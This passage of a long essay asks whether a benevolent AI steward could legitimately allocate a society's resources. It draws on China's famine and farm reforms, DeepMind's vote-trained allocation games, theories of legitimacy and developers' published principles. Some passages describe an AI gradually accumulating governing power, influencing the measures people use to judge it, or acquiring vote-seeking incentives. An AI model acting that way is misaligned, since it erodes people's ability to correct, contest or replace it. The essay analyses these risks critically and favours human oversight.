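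They attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and tried to take everything above what the region needed. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A normally harvests 250 tonnes and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests are 20 per cent smaller. The planner sets quotas that never change, aiming to give all three places the same amount on average.

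| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harvest | 240 | 163 |
| Quota taken every year | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In the bad year the region with the better land goes hungry, while the city still receives its usual 134 tonnes. The two regions have harvested 336 tonnes in total, so equal shares of 112 tonnes for each region and the city would have fed everybody. Meng and colleagues estimate that fixed quotas of this kind explain between 32 and 43 per cent of the deaths. They add that the quotas had a purpose, because adjusting them to reported harvests would have given every village an incentive to under-report.

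Fan and colleagues dispute that the system was inherently rigid. After floods in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it extra grain. Quotas moved with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, which suggests that Beijing could adjust them but did not know that it needed to in those two years. To test this, they compared sales of grain back to villages, which provincial officials controlled, with transfers between provinces, which Beijing controlled. By 1959 provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing's transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

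This evidence shows what each level of government did but only suggests what it knew. Beijing may have received warnings and refused to believe them. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports, and Mao purged him. By late 1960 Mao trusted his officials so little that he sent his bodyguards back to their own villages to find out what was happening.

Almost all of this depended on human failings that a competent AI steward would avoid. It could weigh the grain itself within days, and it would have no frightened officials under it and no pride to protect. But China was also vulnerable because one plan covered the whole country. No province could keep its own farms and grain, and no market price could rise to signal a shortage. If an AI steward's plan contained a different kind of mistake, people would be just as vulnerable.

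### Famine and a free press

Sen (1999) claimed in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He thought China's policies went uncorrected for three years because no newspaper or opposition party could criticise them. He contrasted this with India, which was poorer in many ways but had no famine after independence.

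Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Kenya had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy, but Sen did not claim that every dictatorship has famines. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) gives better counterexamples. In the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, one survey found that people's daily food intake fell from 2,200 calories to nearly 1,200, and registered deaths in 1967 were 34 per cent higher than in 1968. Sudan had elections and a free press when famine struck its south between 1986 and 1989, but southerners had few seats in the assembly and the newspapers largely ignored them. Sen's defenders can answer that Bihar's famine was not "substantial", but his rule then depends a good deal on what counts as substantial. A free press probably does make mass starvation much less likely, as long as editors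 and voters care about the people who are starving.

A free press informs a government and also puts pressure on it. Mao himself said after the famine that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". A benevolent steward would not need the pressure, and it would need the information less than Mao did. But Sen argues that democracy also matters because people work out what they need partly by discussing it. In the Indian state of Kerala, public debate about the effects of large families helped bring the birth rate below China's without coercion. So even a steward that could measure hunger perfectly would still have to learn from people what else to measure.

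### Eighteen households in Anhui

Household farming returned to parts of China almost as soon as the famine ended. In 1961 most villages in Anhui province let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew above a quota. Mao condemned the practice the following year, and the government ended it.

In late 1978, after a severe drought, eighteen households in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly divided the collective's land among themselves. They agreed to raise their leaders' children if the leaders were jailed. Chinese officials later made the village famous and have probably embellished the story. But similar arrangements were spreading through poor parts of the province, and its party secretary, Wan Li, tolerated them. By the end of 1979, a tenth of Anhui's production teams, the village-sized units of collective farming, had adopted such arrangements, compared with 1 per cent nationally,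 according to Sun and Chen's *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*. Beijing at first allowed the system only in poor, remote and mountainous areas. By the end of 1983, 98 per cent of teams had adopted it.

Farm output grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1978 and 1984, compared with 2.9 per cent over the previous 26 years. Over six years, the new rate raises output by 56 per cent and the old rate by 19 per cent. Lin (1989), in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, calculated that agriculture grew by 9.4 per cent a year from 1980 to 1985, the fastest rate in the world.

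Economists still disagree about how much of this growth came from household farming. In 1979 the government also raised the price it paid for crops sold above the quota by about 41 per cent, and farmers were using more fertiliser every year. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, compared provinces that switched at different times and credited household farming with about half of the growth. Fan and Pardey, in *Role of Inputs, Institutions, and Technical Innovations in Stimulating Growth*, think such studies overstate the effect of institutional reform, partly because they leave out agricultural research. Xu Zhun pointed out that Lin had matched each year's harvest with the number of teams that had switched by the end of that year, so some of the growth Lin credited to the reform may have come before it. When Xu used the previous year's number instead, the effect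 was no longer statistically significant.

Sun and Chen used the weather to estimate how much household farming raised crop output. A drought or flood pushed villages towards household farming, but should have had no other effect on the next year's harvest. On that basis, they estimate that a complete switch raised output by about 31 per cent. But they had to drop their controls for individual years to get a usable estimate, so other changes that affected the whole country may account for some of the increase. They also accept that irrigation works built by the collectives helped. Household farming probably made a large difference, but nobody has measured it precisely. Growth slowed after the mid-1980s, which fits a single jump in effort as farmers began to work for themselves.

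### What many decision-makers are for

Households in Xiaogang could act without persuading Beijing that they were right. They needed only each other's cooperation, a provincial leader who looked away, and a harvest that the neighbours could see. Having many decision-makers gives a society variety, because somebody may try what most people think is a mistake, and allows comparison, because the rest can see how it turned out.

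Mill argued in *On Liberty* that because people often get things wrong, there should be different opinions and "different experiments of living". He thought this diversity would be good until mankind was "much more capable than at present of recognising all sides of the truth". An AI might one day be that capable, and this part of his argument would then no longer apply. But he had other reasons for wanting variety, such as that different people flourish in different conditions.

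Friedman's version is harder to dismiss because he granted the planner's competence. He accepted that a government could improve many people's lives immediately by imposing uniform standards in housing or nutrition. But he warned that this would substitute "uniform mediocrity" for the experiments that might "bring tomorrow's laggards above today's mean". A steward that chose today's best diet or school for everyone would also give up such experiments, though its standard might be excellent rather than mediocre.

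Variety and comparison don't automatically work. The officials who reported miraculous yields in 1958 were also copying each other, and their false claims spread because nobody could safely check the fields. Villages that switched to household farming in 1980 may have credited it with gains that came partly from higher prices. Lin (1996) reports that some economists think China's reforms succeeded mainly because of its starting conditions, including a large rural workforce and a fairly decentralised economy, rather than its experiments.

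### One allocator or twenty

Many decision-makers can do better than one when regions can copy each other. Suppose a single allocator has a 5 per cent chance of making an error that harms everyone for ten years. Each person then loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 years on average. Now suppose the country is divided among twenty allocators, each with a 20 per cent chance of a similar error, but a region that has gone wrong copies a better one after a year. Each person then loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 years on average, less than half as much, even though each allocator is four times as likely to err.

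The result depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody corrects an error and on whether the twenty make the same errors.

| Change to the example | Years lost, one allocator | Years lost, twenty allocators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The single allocator corrects its error after two years | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Copying takes five years instead of one | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half of the twenty's errors are common to all and last ten years | 0.5 | 1.1 |

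The single allocator does as well as the twenty if it corrects its errors within four years, or if its chance of error falls to 2 per cent. The twenty lose their advantage if copying takes longer than two and a half years. China's villages took about five years to copy Xiaogang, under a government that first forbade the change and then allowed it only in limited form.

Shared errors matter most, because if all twenty make the same mistake, none of them has anything better to copy and the harm lasts ten years. When just one error in six is shared, the average loss rises to 0.5 years and the advantage disappears. The twenty still have a benefit that the averages don't show. In a typical case four of them are in trouble and the other sixteen can send help, while the single allocator's error harms everybody at once.

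For some errors the single allocator is clearly better. If any region could start a pandemic through a careless laboratory, and each had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 99 per cent. Comparing regions does not help much when a mistake reaches everyone before they can learn from it. A reasonable society might want one authority over dangerous pathogens and many over farms and schools.

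### Many users of one model

Allocators that relied on the same AI would not err independently, and allocators that used different AIs might not either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made similar errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. These were tests with fixed answers, and today's models make far fewer mistakes on them. But the pattern suggests that as models improve, they may increasingly share the errors that remain.

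Something similar happens with questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver. People who use a model can pick up its habits. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write short pieces, some with suggestions from the same AI. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the American ones.

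The clearest evidence of a trade-off between individual and collective gains comes from science. A study of 41 million research papers by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. The study covers many kinds of AI over decades and cannot show that a shared model caused the narrowing. Scientists may instead have moved to topics where data are already plentiful, because AI may help most there.

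Nobody forced these people to follow the machine's advice, and they could compare it with other sources. People living under a steward would have less opportunity to make that comparison. Splitting the steward into twenty regional copies of one model would add little of the independence that the example requires, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. The regions would need different models, different data and, most of all, people who could overrule the models.

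### Could the steward run the experiments?

A competent steward could run experiments without waiting for a drought and eighteen brave households. It could randomly assign one kind of school to fifty towns and another to fifty more, then adopt whichever worked better. Xiaogang's neighbours had no comparison as clean as the one in the Mexican food trial. The steward could also stop a failing trial within weeks and compensate the towns that got the worse school.

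China's central government has run policy trials for decades, and human officials have skewed the results. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected more than 600 trials conducted after 1980 and found that more than 80 per cent took place in areas that were more developed than average. Local politicians also spent extra money to make the trials succeed. The central government did not fully allow for either bias when it extended the policies to the whole country. An AI steward has no career to advance and could avoid both problems. On most practical questions, such as which medicine or bus timetable works best, its trials would probably outperform the scattered experiments of a market.

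But the steward would choose the goal, the measure of success and the moment to stop. Anhui's first experiment with household farming, in 1961, shows the risk. Families grew more food, as the villagers had wanted, but Mao judged the experiment by whether it moved the country towards socialism, and by that measure it had failed. Evidence about harvests could not have saved it, because nobody with the power to continue it judged it by the harvest.

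A benevolent steward would count the harvest accurately, but it could still measure the wrong thing in good faith. Suppose it runs a pilot that gives every child an AI tutor, and test scores, health and reported happiness all rise. Fifteen years later those children, now adults, find it hard to keep a friend who disagrees with them. If the steward did not measure friendship, it will judge the pilot a success and send the tutors to every town. In a country where different people ran the schools, some parents would have refused the tutors for reasons they could hardly explain, and everyone could later have compared their children with the rest.

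The steward might respond by measuring more things, but any list of what to measure depends on somebody's idea of what matters. It might also set aside a tenth of its resources for experiments that anyone could propose, including ones it expected to fail. This would be a great improvement and come close to Mill's wish that people test ways of life in practice whenever they see fit. But it would work only if the steward could not refuse odd proposals or end them early, and then the steward would no longer be the sole allocator of that tenth.

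A region without a steward would be an especially hard experiment for the steward to run alone. Its people would hold their own land and machines, keep their own records and decide for themselves whether they were doing well. If they lived worse, the steward's supporters would have stronger evidence than any argument. If they lived better, a steward with no ambition might take the result better than Mao took Peng's criticism. But it would first have to agree with them about what living better meant, and people in the other regions would need a way to act on the result even if the steward disagreed.

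## An AI that people voted for, and the right to rule

People who could compare life with and without a steward would still need a way to choose between them, and the usual way is to vote. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind tried this on a very small scale in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained an AI to share out money in a game, and most players voted for its rule over rules that people had devised. If an AI can win votes as well as allocate efficiently, the steward's defenders may think this also answers the complaint about legitimacy.

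### Four players and a common fund

Four people played each game. One of them received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Everyone privately decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, although the group gets 1.6. Each player therefore earns the most by keeping all her coins and taking a share of what the others put in.

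The AI's rule competed with three main alternatives. The first divided the fund equally, and the second paid players in proportion to the coins they had put in. The third paid them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they had put in, so a poor player who gave everything got more than a rich one who gave half. Suppose the rich player gives 5 of his 10 coins and the other three each give both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The rich player then gets 4.4 coins under the first rule, 8 under the second and about 2.5 under the third.

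| Rule for sharing the fund | Rich player ends the round with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Under the third rule, the rich player would have earned more by keeping his 10 coins. In a first experiment with 756 people, rich players did not learn to give more under this rule, and they gave less when the others were poorer. Under equal shares, contributions fell as the game went on.

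The researchers collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate how they played. These virtual players also voted, usually for whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to find a rule that won as many virtual votes as possible. They did not build any idea of fairness into the AI. They tested the rule on new people, added the new games to the data and repeated the process.

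The resulting rule resembled the third rival, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. *Deep mechanism design*, a later article, adds that when everyone started with the same amount, the AI overpaid contributors, presumably so that they would learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

New players then tried the AI's rule for ten rounds and a rival for ten rounds, without knowing which was which, and voted.

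| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| In proportion to coins given | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| A rule trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

The human referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded poor players too little for giving generously. However, the AI's rule did not beat the third rival where starting coins were most unequal. It got 47 per cent of the vote, which is statistically a tie.

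### What the players were voting on

Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government". They present the method as a way of designing rules, which elected people would then adopt or reject. They also accept that players might have preferred a human referee had they known which referee was human.

The vote was also much narrower than a vote for a steward. It applied only to four extra rounds of a game that lasted under half an hour, and a rule that won three of the four votes had only a 75 per cent chance of being used. Dividing the fund equally amounted to having no allocator, so some players were in effect choosing between the AI and no allocator, and two-thirds of them chose the AI. But the AI's rule ignored everything about them except their coins. The AI had no memory, so a player's past could not count against her. A steward that ran an economy would need to know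 far more about people.

The result against the rule trained on selfish players matters most for a steward. That rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, but it lost because the rich player stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. The others did well only if he kept contributing, so they had a reason not to neglect him. An automated economy doesn't need anybody's contribution, so a steward could neglect a quarter of the population without making the rest poorer, and might win a majority in every vote by doing so. Koster and colleagues recognise that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's objective.

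Training an AI to win votes also undermines the assumption that the steward has no ambition. An AI that learns whatever wins votes has the same incentive as a politician seeking re-election. It would do well by pleasing voters in the months before a vote, as Singapore's government seems to have done with its upgrading programme.

### A rule that players could understand

The coin game starts afresh each round, but a real economy can run out of resources. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a manager hands out flowers from a field of 200. Players keep some as pay and send the rest back, and the returned flowers increase by 40 per cent. If the field empties, nobody gets anything more.

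When the manager shared the flowers equally, only 5 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last sent back, 60 per cent lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who once sent nothing back got nothing from then on. This time the researchers trained an AI to raise the players' total earnings rather than to win votes. Its players earned about 150 per cent more than players under the best simple rule. Of its games, 65 per cent lasted, and in more than half of those everyone was still taking part. The AI typically cut people off for one to five rounds if they sent nothing back, then made them a generous offer. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks in which each participant is also a local pool of resources.

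The AI's behaviour was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. Until the field was almost full, the rule rewarded players who sent flowers back. After that, it shared flowers more equally. Players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI. Players under a retrained AI later earned slightly more, but their earnings were less equal. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the retrained AI, and were keener to play under it again.

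The instructions may explain part of this preference. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, while players under the AI read only that the manager aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the rule's simplicity from the effect of explaining it. But players under the AI knew about as much as people would know under a benevolent steward that published only its aim, and they seem not to have been very satisfied with that.

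### What people say about AI decisions

In 2020 the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment with 572 members of a German online panel, who read about how the European Union divides its budget. Some read that politicians decided, some that an AI decided alone, and some that politicians approved an AI's suggestions. All of them saw the same budget. On a five-point scale, people rated the AI acting alone about half a point below the politicians on whether citizens had a say, and about a third of a point lower on the fairness of the process. They were also less willing to accept the AI's decision. The politicians themselves scored only 1.9 on giving citizens a say.

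When politicians kept the final decision, involving an AI did little damage to their perceived legitimacy. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, found much the same when they asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. People thought they had slightly less say if an AI helped officials to decide, but their views of the procedure and the results did not detectably differ. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security didn't change this. Lünich and colleagues did not test an AI deciding alone. They cite a German survey in which about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions. A 2019 survey of several European countries found that 25 per cent were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

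These opinions are reactions to a few paragraphs about a system that nobody had used, and they might change a good deal if people had lived well under an AI for ten years. They also show only whether people accept such a system, not whether it has the right to rule.

### The case for rule by the competent

Mill, who feared for individuality under communism, also argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that educated people should have more votes than others. He insisted, though, that everyone who paid some tax and could read, write and do simple sums should have at least one vote. His proposal was a mild form of epistocracy, and the American philosopher Jason Brennan defended stronger forms in *Against Democracy* (2016).

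Brennan begins by arguing that nobody should go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence or disliked the defendant's face. Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't escape them, and many know very little about what they are deciding. Brennan concludes that people have a right to have such decisions made competently and in good faith, and that we should prefer epistocracy if it turns out to work better than democracy. He discusses several versions, including one that estimates statistically what the public would choose if it were better informed. By assumption, a benevolent steward would meet his standard more fully than any electorate.

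Meeting the standard of competence doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Brennan accepts this, since he claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. A hospital should stop a drunk surgeon from operating, but a sober surgeon still needs the patient's consent.

On the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgment. A patient with a heart condition has reason to stay alive, and will probably manage it better by taking the dose her doctor sets than by working out her own, even if she doesn't understand the pharmacology. In the same way, people have reason to leave enough water for their neighbours, and a steward could help them do it by setting rations.

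Raz's account supports a good deal of authority for a steward, but how much depends on the person and the matter. A pharmacist, for example, owes her doctor less deference about drugs than other patients do. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Housing falls somewhere between water and marriage. The account works best where people agree about what they have reason to do. The climbers, the house-hunters and the sect with its graves in the same valley disagree about this, so a steward that settled their dispute could not claim merely to be helping each of them do what they already had reason to do.

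### Being right and being the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known answer to epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that being right about what everybody should do does not make someone their boss. The mistake of thinking it does is now known as the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund thought that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that no list of wise rulers would meet this standard. For example, educated voters tend to be richer and may share biases that nobody has yet identified. This part of his argument is about human rulers, and it is weaker against an AI with no class or income. A reasonable person could still suspect a hidden bias, because people chose the AI's aims and it learned from what people wrote. That suspicion would become harder to defend if the steward treated every group well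 for fifty years. But even a perfect record would only be evidence that the steward's judgments are correct, and would leave open what gives it the right to rule.

Estlund described a case in which someone comes under another person's authority without agreeing to it. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks that this puts him under her authority even if he does. By the same reasoning, a steward that could feed everyone in a famine might have authority over a village with spare grain, whether or not the village had voted for it. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. An automated economy that produces plenty is hardly an emergency, so this argument gives a steward temporary authority at most.

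Other defences of democracy lose more force when the expert is an AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that many different minds deliberating together decide better than a few experts, but this argument fails against a steward that decides better than everyone together. Another defence is that giving educated people extra votes insults their neighbours by ranking them lower. An AI that ruled all citizens alike would not rank any of them above another. Some people may also find it easier to obey a machine than a neighbour.

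### What a people could still achieve

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that decides better than any humans, alone or together. He offers a different objection, that epistocracy doesn't give a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and thinks it applies however good machines become at finding the right decision.

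Mill had a similar worry about a perfectly good despot managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people", but he was concerned about what would happen to their abilities. Donahue's objection is about what people would have done themselves, and it would hold even if a steward kept everyone mentally active. The British government that issued the Control of Engagement Order also founded the National Health Service, which many British people regard as something the country did together. A steward could provide better hospitals, but nobody would have argued for them, voted for them or agreed to pay for them.

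Switzerland shows how long people can be made to wait for such achievements. In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should vote in national elections, and 67 per cent said no. In 1971, 66 per cent said yes. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept women out of local votes until a federal court overruled them in 1990. The men of 1971 and the women who had campaigned for decades achieved something that the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden did not. But if a wise ruler had given women the vote in 1959, they would have had it twelve years earlier. It is hard to believe that those women should have waited so that the country could change its own mind.

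So the objection identifies a real loss, but other things can outweigh it. It would be seriously wrong, for example, to withhold a cure so that a people could discover it for themselves. The objection is stronger where the harm of waiting is small, or where people reasonably disagree about what counts as progress, as they do about how much a society owes its farm animals or how it should remember its dead. It also seems to show that AI rule would be worse for people in one respect, not that an AI would have no right to rule, since a government can spoil much that is valuable and still be legitimate.

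People could also lose the chance of collective achievement without a steward. If voters asked an AI for the right answer before every election and always followed its advice, they would deserve little credit for the results. Advice would leave room for collective achievement only if they argued with it.

### Six conditions for an AI that governs

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026), who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, tries to work out where existing theories of government stop working. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited mandate such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. The AI sincerely tries to do its job, and human institutions can suspend it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost tests it against six conditions, each of which he regards as necessary.

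| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution that he compares | How he classes the AI's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces sanctions | Central banks | Technical progress might solve it |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Technical progress might solve it |
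| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Better institutions might solve it |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutions might solve it |

Rost's central claim is that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled can understand each other roughly as well as people usually do. Most legislators could not set interest rates, for example, but they can see whether the central bank is keeping inflation on target, and they can question and eventually replace its governor. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still apply. Rost thinks these checks would weaken together under an AI that nobody could understand,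 because they all depend on people being able to judge its work.

As with the twenty funders, adding more checks helps little unless they are independent. If three independent checks each catch 70% of serious errors, fewer than 3% get past all three, but if the three checks miss the same errors, 30% get through.

Rost considers the objection that his test is rigged, because he took its conditions from theories that expect citizens to understand their rulers and then applied them to a ruler he had defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. The mixed results show that some institutions can pass, but not that any ruler much cleverer than its subjects could. His more convincing reply is that the failures show which parts of the theory relied on an assumption nobody had needed to state.

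The argument depends on the difference between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that no human could follow. The Wisconsin algorithm was hidden because its maker kept it secret, a problem that better tools or stricter laws can address. Rost expects a very capable AI's reasoning to be beyond people even when they can inspect it, and argues that forcing it to reason in ways they can follow would remove its advantage. The flower game gives some reason to doubt this. Koster and colleagues could not easily explain their AI, but they could extract a simple rule that did nearly as well and that players liked better. A national economy is far more complicated than four people and a field of flowers, so a comprehensible rule might perform much worse than the AI there, though people could still reasonably choose the rule.

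People can also judge a steward by its results without following its reasoning, as they judge a central bank by inflation. Most people know, for example, whether they have a decent home. But Rost points out that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and that it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about.

An economic steward would have more difficulty meeting the conditions than the AI that Rost imagined, because it would control much more. Rost also describes how a limited mandate could grow into a stewardship. Legislators who saw the AI do well with one task would hand over another, and a crisis would justify a third. Each step could be democratic, but people might end up with a steward without ever having voted for one.

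### Voting away the vote

Suppose instead that people vote openly and 60 per cent choose a permanent steward. The other 40 per cent have not consented. Losers in an ordinary election have reason to accept the result partly because they can try again, but a vote that rules out further votes removes this reason.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because someone who does gives up the very freedom that makes his choice worth respecting. Germany's 1949 constitution applies a similar principle by forbidding even a large majority to abolish democracy. Its drafters remembered that parliament had voted in March 1933 to let Hitler make laws alone. This clause also binds later generations without asking them, but it does so to keep a choice open to them.

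Newfoundland came close to such an experiment. In the early 1930s it was a self-governing dominion, like Canada, and could not pay its debts. A British royal commission blamed years of political corruption and recommended a break from party politics. The legislature agreed to suspend self-government, although the prime minister had promised at the 1932 election to consult voters first. From 1934 a British governor and six appointed commissioners ruled. Britain promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself and its people asked for it.

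Wartime military bases made Newfoundland solvent in the early 1940s, but Britain waited until after the war to let voters choose how they would be governed. In June 1948, 14 per cent voted to keep the commission. The rest divided between self-government and joining Canada, and in a second vote 52 per cent chose Canada. Britain had put Canada on the ballot although an elected convention in Newfoundland had voted against including it.

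The commission was a decent government that improved health services and schools, but few people wanted to keep it. They got their choice back because a government elsewhere eventually kept a promise, and that government also decided what the options would be. Anyone who wants a steward that people can dismiss should therefore ask who would call the vote and who would write the question.

### How long a vote lasts

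Thomas Jefferson argued that past votes should bind people for only about nineteen years. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used mortality tables to calculate that half of all living adults would be dead by then, and concluded that every constitution should lapse after that time because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements, such as roads and the benefits of a war of independence, and owe something in return. He feared that letting constitutions expire every nineteen years would leave people unsure of their property and encourage factions to fight over each renewal.

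Even though people live longer now, a steward's mandate would still wear out fairly quickly. If everyone votes from 18 and dies at 80, and equal numbers reach 18 each year, half of the voters after 31 years would not have voted in the original decision. If 60 per cent had voted for the steward, with equal support in every age group, the original supporters would make up less than half of the electorate after about ten years. Newer voters might well support the steward too, but they would have to be asked.

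The wording of the question would matter a great deal. If the steward continues unless a majority dismisses it, inertia will probably keep it in place, whereas a mandate that lapses unless renewed forces voters to decide. But if dismissal is easy, a majority annoyed by some small matter could end an arrangement that a minority, such as dialysis patients, need to stay alive. Requiring two votes a few years apart would guard against a sudden change of mood without letting one generation decide permanently.

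Voters also need a workable alternative. Newfoundland still had fishermen, merchants and former politicians in 1948. After thirty years of a steward, there might be nobody who knew how to run a power grid or a hospital, and voters would then be choosing between the steward and chaos. Good service by the steward would make this more likely, because people rarely keep up skills they don't need. To show voters whether they could still manage without the steward, a society could ask a separate group, with a different AI, to run supplies in each region in turn, for a year at a time. This would waste some resources, but an automated economy could spare them.

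### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI, one of the companies that might build a steward, promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Its more recent Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, adds that humanity should control the use of AI, and rules out using the models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

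Anthropic went into more detail in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company notes that people who seized power in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate. It wants its models to refuse to cooperate, as some of those others did, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Its tests for whether power is legitimate are whether people gained it by a fair process, whether it is subject to checks such as courts, elections or a free press, and whether they act openly. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could take back.

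By these criteria, a steward that won a fair and open vote would still need courts or voters able to overrule it. The documents are also promises by companies about their own products. Both companies have rewritten their guidance more than once and can do so again without anyone's vote.

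## Kuwait and the argument from abundance

Many of the disputes in the earlier cases arose from shortages, such as those of flats in Singapore, grain in China or paper for a pamphlet. A steward with enough machines could end many of them by giving both sides what they want. Its defenders can therefore admit that people would have no other provider and little control over this one, but argue that this hardly matters because people who have more than enough have little reason to care who allocates it.

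### From Keynes to universal high income

The English economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known early version of this argument in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that in a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off, and that mankind might have solved its economic problem by then. People would work perhaps three hours a day and would struggle to fill the rest of their time. Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown about as much as he expected, but people there still work far more than three hours a day.

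Later versions of Keynes's claim often leave out a limit he put on it. He distinguished needs we feel whatever our neighbours have, such as hunger, from needs we feel only because meeting them lifts us above other people. He thought plenty would satisfy the first kind, but that the second might be insatiable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks what would give life a purpose in a world that is already well governed and where technology can do everything people now do. He therefore assumes the good government that is in dispute here. Elon Musk told Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023 that AI would bring a universal high income rather than a basic one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". But they list concentration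 of power among the main dangers, and argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up.

The argument is strong. A rich enough steward could give 300 square metres to both the sculptor and the family of five. A parcel that suits nobody does no harm if people can throw it away and order another. Anyone who still objects has to say what people would lack.

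No country has been that rich, but Kuwait has some of the relevant features. Its government gets its money from oil and investments, depends little on its citizens' work, and has given them a great deal for decades.

### What Kuwaitis receive

According to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the state owns most of the country's productive assets and employs nearly all Kuwaitis. Its sovereign wealth fund held assets worth about 640 per cent of GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars, at the end of 2025. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens, so the fund is worth around $670,000 per citizen.

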